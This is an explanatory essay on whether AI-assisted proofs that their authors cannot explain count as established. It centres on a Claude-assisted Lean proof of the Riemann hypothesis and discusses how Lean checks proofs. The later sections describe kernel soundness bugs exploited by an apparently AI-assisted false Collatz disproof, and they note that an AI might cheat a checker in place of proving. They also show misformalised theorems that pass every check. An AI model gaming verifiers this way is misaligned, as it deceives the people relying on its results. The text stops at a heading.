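# Whether AI-assisted results that their authors cannot explain should count as established

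## The question and the proof that made it pressing

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the next day other mathematicians had confirmed by computer that the proof was correct. A week later nobody, including Alpöge, had published a full explanation of why it works.

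Mathematicians have usually expected a proof to show both that a statement is true and why it is true. AI systems can now show that a statement is true without explaining why, and some people publish AI-assisted results that they do not understand themselves. This raises the question of whether a result that its own authors cannot explain should count as established, meaning that people accept it as settled and build on it. A second question is whether AI assistance makes knowledge more fragile, the physicist Richard Feynman's word for what people learn without understanding. The dispute is sharpest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because there a computer can certify that an argument is correct even if nobody understands it.

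### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become less common among larger numbers. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, estimates how many primes lie below any given number. Up to one million, the best-known form of the estimate gives about 78,628 primes, while the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis would limit how large this error can be for any given number.

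Bernhard Riemann put it in terms of the zeta function. For s above 1 this is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that the same quantity equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s at which ζ(s) = 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. If all the real parts are 1/2, the error up to x stays below a fixed multiple of √x·log x, which is less than 550 when x is one million. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this is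 the best possible control over the count.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which track primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. Alpöge's proof covers both hypotheses. Whether people accept it matters a good deal, because mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems become established once the hypothesis is.

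### Informal proof, formal proof and Lean

Nearly all published mathematics consists of informal proofs, which are written for people in ordinary mathematical prose and leave routine steps to the reader. Experts fill in those steps and decide whether they believe the proof, which can take years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages, as Konstantin Kakaes recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

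In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a fixed logical language, and each step is small enough for a program to check. Such a program is called a proof assistant, and the one that matters most in this debate is Lean. Its kernel, a small core that does the final checking, is the part users have to trust. Lean also has a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, so someone proving a result about the zeta function doesn't have to start by defining the real numbers.

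The hypothesis was in Lean before anyone had a proof of it. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, thanks to a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. In a list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics it takes a single line:

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`

The code before `:=` gives the theorem's name and statement. The proof should come after `:=`, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Alpöge's release in effect replaces `sorry` with 17 million lines of code.

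No team of people could have typed that in a few weeks. Formalising a proof by hand is slow, expert work, and until the summer of 2026 AI systems did it badly. Then in early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines. By 9 November the company could do the same in 30 hours, Kakaes reports, and a formal verification of Helfgott's theorem followed the next day. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had also put its whole result into Lean when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formal proofs were therefore already familiar as companions to AI-made results, but the one in November was unusual because it came alone.

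### The release and the checks

Alpöge posted a four-page note and the code on his website, but there was no paper. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, counted 175,187 files in the archive. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a running record of the checks and of attempts at explanation.

The note does sketch the strategy, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the sketch at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Detecting repeated vanishing requires something like a derivative, which whole numbers don't have. Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric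 function into another. Each link in the chain serves as one more order of vanishing, and a sum over primes up to X needs about √X links. Alpöge had guided the work to this point from a toy problem, and then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

A specialist can recognise a plan in that sketch but could not rebuild the proof from it. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He also warned that where Claude was the expert, parts of his account paraphrased an AI-written summary and might make no sense.

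Checking the proof went much faster than reading it. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that declares "full confidence" in the proof. Two organisations endorsed it: the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that has worked on Lean since 2023, as Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* records, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. The communities confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, and experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was identical to Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers had then accepted the proof itself.

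Individual mathematicians did much of this work. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had most of the results on the day of the release, and his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) covers all five theorems in the archive, including the generalised hypothesis. He put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero" (Faisal, 2026, *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*). Rubinstein ran his own checks, including one in which a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no error.

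So the theorem is proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof on 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), but recognition does not bear on whether the proof is correct. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) describes a supposed refutation that spread online. Most people who came across it could not judge the mathematics and had to go by who had run which checks. Everyone who now believes the theorem is in roughly the same position.

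### How long the proof is

Reports give the proof's length as 17 million lines, 250,000 pages or 60,000 pages. Only the line count is reliable, because anyone can download the files and count the lines, and both Rubinstein and the joint statement give that figure.

In his announcement, Alpöge gave 250,000 pages as the length of a written-out version of the proof and said that posting it would be inappropriate. People believed him, and the figure spread internationally. The mathematician Olle Häggström repeated it without comment in his otherwise careful account, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the figure had been a joke. He had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Imperatrice's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that he also described his code as full of garbage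 but did not withdraw the proof.

It is less clear what the joke was. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a post in which Alpöge wrote, "I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx." "Lengthmaxx" is slang for making something as long as possible, so he may well have had a real document, generated from the code and padded for fun. The number was at least believable, since seventeen million lines, printed at sixty to a page, would fill about 283,000 pages.

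Landymore gives the paper's true length as 60,000 pages but names no source. There is no published paper to measure, so the figure is best left aside.

The length of the first version is a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. According to Rubinstein's page, it is about 76,000 lines long in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition is more than two hundred times shorter than the original, and it passed the same kind of checks within a day. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink quickly.

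### Whether anyone has explained it

The shorter version is also a formal proof, and by the last week of November nobody had turned either version into a complete explanation. Rubinstein came closest. One day after the release he posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and a day later a second version of 265 pages. The guide derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two further estimates that it proves from published theorems. The new mathematics is needed to prove the central inequality, which the guide reduces to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. Readers can learn from the guide what the new mathematics has to establish, but they still have to go to the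 code to learn why it holds.

This is some progress for two days' work, but it leaves open when to expect a full explanation. According to the summary of reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge is more hopeful and intends to study the argument, speak about it and write it up properly. The quick shortening of the code somewhat supports his view, though removing unneeded code is a different task from finding the underlying idea.

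### Prompter, author, checker and reader

Ordinarily, the mathematician who proves a theorem finds the argument, writes it down and takes responsibility for it, and a referee checks it by reading it. When AI is used, these tasks can be divided among different people, and some may not be done by any person.

The prompter sets the AI to work and steers it, while the author puts their name to the result and answers for it. In this case Alpöge was both, and he gave Claude much of the credit. The amount of steering varies widely. In a dispatch that Torres summarises, Kakaes contrasts Alpöge, who guided Claude for months with expert knowledge of the field, with the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each.

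A checker finds out whether a proof is correct and need not understand it, while a reader works through it to learn why the theorem is true. Sutherland and Rubinstein are both number theorists, but they based their verdicts on what the kernels accepted. Both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, a version of Claude that operates a computer. Many people have started working through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to understand why it is true, but no one has finished.

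All four roles could be filled even with AI doing most of the mathematics. In August 2026 Claude produced a partial result related to the hypothesis and wrote it up as a paper. Anthropic said at the time that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman had examined the work, before the public heard of it, to understand it and see how it related to earlier research, and that another member of staff had produced a Lean version with Claude.

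On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Unlike Alpöge, who had a correct proof but could not yet have given a talk explaining it, Masullo could presumably explain his ideas to an audience but did not have a correct proof.

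The mathematician Terence Tao has proposed an explanation requirement, under which authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. If posting code counts as publishing, the rule would probably have held back a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November until Alpöge had learned much more of the mathematics in it. It might well have allowed Masullo's draft to be published.

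## What it can mean for a result to be established

When Alpöge's code passed its checks, the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem that no journal had published and no textbook could yet teach. People who ask whether such a result is "established" can mean several different things, and part of the disagreement comes from running them together. A result can have at least five statuses:

1. It is correct if its proof contains no errors, whether or not anyone knows that.
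2. It is checked once people other than the author, or a proof assistant, have gone through every step.
3. It is published once a journal or similar outlet with referees has accepted it. Posting a file online is not enough.
4. It is accepted once experts rely on it in their own work without adding "if this is right".
5. It is absorbed once textbooks present it in a settled form and students learn it from them.

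Correctness depends only on the argument, but the other statuses depend on what people have done, and people make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error in it.

Most good proofs used to gain these statuses roughly in order. Whoever found a proof had to understand it, so they could usually explain it to a referee, and later to everyone else.

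### Tao's route from solutions to theory

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) works out what mathematicians want from a solved problem besides the solution. The essay, dated 18 August, grew out of his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians were trying to achieve.

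Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to build theories, understand the world and train their successors. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the rest. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which other people took up and students eventually learned. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and trust that the other benefits would follow.

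Tao expects AI to weaken that connection because of Goodhart's law, which he quotes in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He argues that AI is especially likely to cause this because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it good at finding the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements that are easy to count and advertise.

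Tao then tries to write down the goal of problem solving, and has to revise it four times. His first version is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This rewards wrong solutions, and any mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao therefore adds the requirement that solutions be verified.

But an AI system could produce a long proof that passes every check but that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted it. Tao warned in August that this might soon happen with a major result, and it did three months later. His third version of the goal therefore adds that authors should communicate the result clearly and that other mathematicians should understand it.

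Clear writing can also become a target. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar but tend to spend too long on trivial points and too little on the new idea. He expects them to improve, and worries that they will then become too smooth. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty lies. A highly polished text can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones, so people read it comfortably and learn little. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes, and recalls that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. The fourth version of the goal also requires digestion and acceptance, meaning that other mathematicians work the result into their own research.

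Authors can't get a result accepted by themselves, however good their tools, because acceptance takes editors, referees and willing readers. An accepted result may still appear in the literature only in its first, awkward form. Tao's last revision is that the field should incorporate the result into its definitive theory. Someone has to restate it in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it to neighbouring results. He calls this canonicalisation and considers it the slowest and most valuable part of the process.

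The single goal has split into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted and incorporating it into the theory. If AI mostly speeds up the early stages, work will pile up at the later ones, with verified proofs still needing a readable account, readable papers needing referees, and published papers needing someone to work them into the theory. Tao calls this "proof indigestion".

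This account of what mathematicians want is hard to fault, but its implications for the word "established" are less clear. Each revision shows that a result is worth less without the next stage, but none of the revisions after verification shows that the result is in doubt. Someone who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof needs it to be true, and a verified proof shows that it is. The pipeline supports Tao's rule about talks only if holding results back is a good way to get the later stages done.

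Mathematicians also differ about which stage matters most. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. On that view, verification is the most important stage.

Tao predicts that AI will help least with canonicalisation, but work on automating it may already be on the way. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a talk from the same month as Tao's essay, Hariharan (2026) also separates verifying a result from canonising it, but the last part is titled "Towards Autocanonisation".

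### The Poincaré conjecture: accepted without a journal

Tao treats publication as part of acceptance, but a result can have either without the other. The Poincaré conjecture, from 1904, is that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in three papers that he posted online in 2002 and 2003 but never submitted to a journal. He used Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a process that smooths out a curved space much as heat evens out along a metal bar, and showed how to handle the places where the flow breaks down.

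The papers were terse, and other people did much of the work of getting the proof accepted. Perelman lectured on it in the United States in 2003 and answered questions. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they checked the argument, and a journal published the notes in 2008. John Morgan and Gang Tian published a book in 2007 that set out the proof in detail, as 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは？* (2026) recounts. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman its million-dollar prize in March 2010, more than seven years after his first paper. He declined it because he objected to the institute's decision not to honour Hamilton as well, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

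Publishing Perelman's papers in a journal would have added very little, since experts had already examined them more thoroughly than most journals could have arranged. But the case only weakly supports accepting results that nobody can explain, because Perelman understood his proof and other experts could recover the ideas from his papers.

### The abc conjecture: published without acceptance

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide any of them. In 4 + 5 = 9 those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, which is bigger than c. This is the usual pattern, but there are exceptions, such as 1 + 8 = 9, where d is only 6. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, however small, only finitely many such triples have

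c > d^(1+ε).

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture that used inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a large theory he had developed himself. Other number theorists could not follow the proof. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, who had studied the papers closely, reported a gap at a crucial step, Corollary 3.12.

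Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in its journal in 2021, but this changed few minds. Lenz's *What is the status of the ABC conjecture in 2026?* (2026) gives the conflict of interest as one reason why experts still did not accept the proof in March 2026. nLab, a reference wiki for mathematicians, lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture and describes Mochizuki's proof of it as incorrect.

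In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Kirti Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and that his own work supplies what is missing. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, writes in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that he sees no point in non-experts discussing Joshi's proof until another expert has gone through it, is convinced by it and can explain it to others. Woit is in effect describing what a proof needs to start gaining acceptance, and he includes an expert's ability to explain it.

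Mochizuki has begun to formalize IUT in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out a five-stage plan that starts with the disputed step. In April his group was still in the early, "skeletal" part of the first stage, and the code was not ready for release. He considers the logic of the theory simple, and his main purpose is to record it so precisely that nobody can misread it, rather than to verify it.

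If Mochizuki finishes formalising his proof in Lean, the code will settle the argument in his favour, but a failure to finish will settle nothing. As Timothy Chow noted in a comment on Woit's post, if the argument has a gap that Mochizuki won't acknowledge, he can always blame the people doing the formalising, or Lean itself. No program can show that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing, so rejecting a claimed proof still takes expert judgement, even when a machine could have confirmed a good one.

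A different proof may soon settle the conjecture. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved abc and solved many other famous problems in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that he had released only the statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof, so there was nothing yet to check. If the proofs appear and pass checking, abc will be a theorem, even though Mochizuki's argument for it may still be wrong.

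### Proofs that nobody will vouch for

Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems database collects the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Tao reports that by August it contained dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. He thinks many are likely to be correct, but no expert had volunteered to verify and vouch for a substantial number of the submissions. In several cases, the submitters had said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

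Such a proof may well be correct, but it has none of the other statuses. It is in a much worse position than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could fully explain but dozens of people had helped to check.

The First Proof project gives some idea of how often an unchecked AI proof is correct. Its organisers gave four AI systems, all publicly available in late May 2026, ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This counts the best of four attempts at each problem, so a single submission would have done worse. But the referees also graded the exposition, so some of the failures may have been correct but badly written, and models have improved since May. An unchecked AI proof is therefore well worth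 examining, but not yet reliable enough to build on.

OpenAI's October release raised the same problem on a larger scale. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of its 722 papers came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Even the papers with code need further tests because an AI system wrote the code, and by mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

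These proofs first need checking. An explanation would help an expert check them, but so would a formal proof, which someone could test without being an expert in the problem. Everyone would then know which of the problems are solved, though this might not persuade anyone to study the solutions.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

Few organisations have had to write down what counts as acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute has, because it must decide who wins the prizes for its seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Poincaré conjecture. The current rules date from 2018 and appear in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). They set four conditions for a prize:

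1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The solution has achieved general acceptance in "the global mathematics community".
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description.

An outlet normally qualifies only if it has a named editorial board and a published process for having suitable experts verify papers. The institute may look for evidence of acceptance in independent articles and books about the solution, conferences on it and awards for it. If it then decides the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.

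The requirement of global acceptance would rule out a proof like Mochizuki's, which has few supporters outside its author's circle. The rules do allow for a case like Perelman's, because the institute can relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. But it cannot shorten the wait without changing the rules, so even if it counted Alpöge's website as a publication, it could not award the Riemann prize before late 2028.

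The rules do not mention understanding, but the institute's statements about the AI proofs do. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", expressed hope for "waves of new human understanding" and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". Lean had already checked the proof by then, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that mathematicians would need some time to understand its significance.

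The Navier–Stokes result may also have trouble meeting the fourth condition. OpenAI's solution relies on an external force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but according to Scientific American, many experts had imagined a version without it, and some may think OpenAI has found a loophole. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, but this has limited effect because the institute doesn't take applications.

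The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". It expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It also says the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

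This goes beyond the text of the rules. Mathematicians could come to accept the Riemann hypothesis and cite it freely because of the computer checks alone, and a published version of the proof might then meet every written condition. But the institute has sole discretion to interpret its rules, so in practice its view will determine whether it awards the prize.

### Results established by experiment

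In empirical science, a result can be established long before anyone explains it. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Mogens Schou and his colleagues in Denmark tested it against a placebo in 1954, and later trials showed that it also helps prevent relapses. Researchers still disagree about how it works. Psychiatrists prescribe it anyway, because the evidence from the trials doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism.

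Engineers sometimes build machines that work before they can explain how. In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to configure a reprogrammable chip. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. After a few thousand generations he had one that worked. It used fewer than 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, and at first he could not explain how it told the tones apart. A few cells had no visible path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It also performed worse when he loaded the same design onto another part of the chip. Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much of the explanation.

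Mathematicians don't let experiments establish a theorem in this way. By November 2026, computers had long since confirmed that the first 12 trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann expected, but his hypothesis was still a conjecture. Mathematicians have good reason to be cautious. The best-known estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high at every value anyone has computed, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Mathematicians expect this to happen first at a number with more than 300 digits.

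A machine-checked proof that nobody understands resembles both kinds of result. The direct evidence for it is experimental, since people ran programs on many computers and the programs accepted the file. But the file contains a proof, so if the checks are right, the theorem covers every zero, including those that no computer will ever reach.

This makes an unexplained theorem safer to use than an unexplained drug or circuit. Doctors want to know how lithium works partly to predict which patients it won't help, and Thompson's circuit worked less well when he moved it a short distance. A theorem comes with its conditions written down, and it can't fail where they hold. Someone adapting the proof to a new problem has no such guarantee, much like Thompson when he moved his circuit.

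## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The argument for trusting a theorem that nobody can explain is that if every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true, whoever wrote the proof and whether or not anyone understands the whole of it. A computer can check the steps more carefully than any person. People who accept this argument can trust the theorem without trusting the AI that wrote the proof or hearing its prompter explain it. They still have to trust the checking, so it matters what a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people.

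### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) writes that this quickly became the accepted definition, yet he knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit a paper with proofs in that form. Such proofs would have been unbearably long, but proof assistants made the idea practical.

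Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_flip (r s : Prop) : r ∧ s → s ∧ r :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The statement means that for any two propositions r and s, if "r and s" holds, then "s and r" holds. The proof term, which is the data that Lean treats as the proof, comes after `:=`. A proof of "r and s" is a pair consisting of a proof of r and a proof of s. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the first half into a proof of the second. The function here takes such a pair, `h`, and returns its right part followed by its left part.

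The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. The returned pair has a proof of s followed by a proof of r, so it proves "s and r", and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap the two, the kernel would have found a proof of r where the statement requires a proof of s and rejected the file. A proof with 17 million lines needs far more of these comparisons, but the kernel does the same kind of work.

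Few people write proof terms by hand. An author can replace the second line with `by grind`, which makes Lean search for a proof. The search program may have bugs, and an AI system may guess or cheat, but either one has to produce a proof term, and the kernel checks the term in the same way wherever it came from. In *Lean*, their notes for a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and they think it suits AI-assisted mathematics well. The people who checked the Riemann hypothesis did not have to judge whether Claude's reasoning was sensible.

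### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians generally accept, but an author can add more. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axioms. The command `#print axioms` reveals such additions by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` inserts in place of a missing proof.

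The list of axioms a theorem depends on needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a report on a website with 26 Lean files behind its pages, gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. In Lean 4.36.0 the theorem depends on one more axiom than in the previous release, although nobody had changed the file. The added axiom is one of Lean's three standard ones, so it did no harm.

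A bug in the kernel is more worrying, because it could let the kernel accept an invalid step. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, from which anything follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

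The disproof had also passed a second, independent kernel called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language so that it would not share the official kernel's mistakes. But Kumar used a week-old version that had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed, and the disproof exploited both kernels' bugs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

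Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical of independent checkers. Its author, who has long worked on proof assistants, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down together with the first one. Two days later de Moura reported some cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all those he found. This shows that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses, but because Selsam was hunting for bugs, it doesn't tell us how often an honest proof runs into one.

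An author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, since reaching it requires bypassing Lean's usual front end. But an AI system might exploit one because cheating is easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

Lean's on-screen display is less trustworthy than its kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean puts blue ticks beside a short, meaningless proof. The bug was in the code that splits strings, which is outside the kernel.

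Lean's developers have since made such failures much less likely. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a single command now rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, called con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a proof of `False` if ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. This assurance is partly circular because the official kernel checked that proof, and a compiler could still introduce an error when it turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method.

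A faulty checker can accept a false proof. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, list an old kernel bug in the proof assistant Coq, a 1994 Pentium processor that did some divisions wrongly, and Ken Thompson's demonstration that a compromised compiler can sabotage a correct program. They conclude that trust in machine-made proofs remains precarious. That seems too pessimistic for a proof that many people have checked on different machines with separately written kernels. A false theorem would get through only if all those systems wrongly accepted the same file.

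Rerunning the checks can require a powerful computer, however. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs Xena, to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

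### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, the divisors smaller than itself. Six is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect, and this file appears to answer them:

```
import Mathlib

def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

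theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The theorem states that an odd perfect number exists, and the proof uses 1 as the example. The definition calls n perfect if all its divisors, including n itself, add up to n. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 meets the definition. By this definition 6 is not perfect, since its divisors add up to 12. If the author had written `n.properDivisors` instead of `n.divisors`, the proof would fail, because 1 has no proper divisors and the sum would be 0.

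A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the theorem it is supposed to express. Such a statement can have a valid proof that uses no unusual axioms, so checking the proof with more kernels would not reveal the error. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny built six misleading files, most of which appear to show that 2 + 2 = 5. Printing the axioms exposed two, and rerunning the kernel separately exposed another. The remaining three passed every automated check, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

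Some misformalisations are easier to catch than others. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks fine, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove the false statement, and someone will eventually work out why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof and everyone may stop looking for the error.

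Artificial Wasteland's website had a milder version of the problem. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files, but when its owners compared the files with the site's pages, they found and fixed thirteen statements that were stronger than what the code proved.

### Reading the statement without the proof

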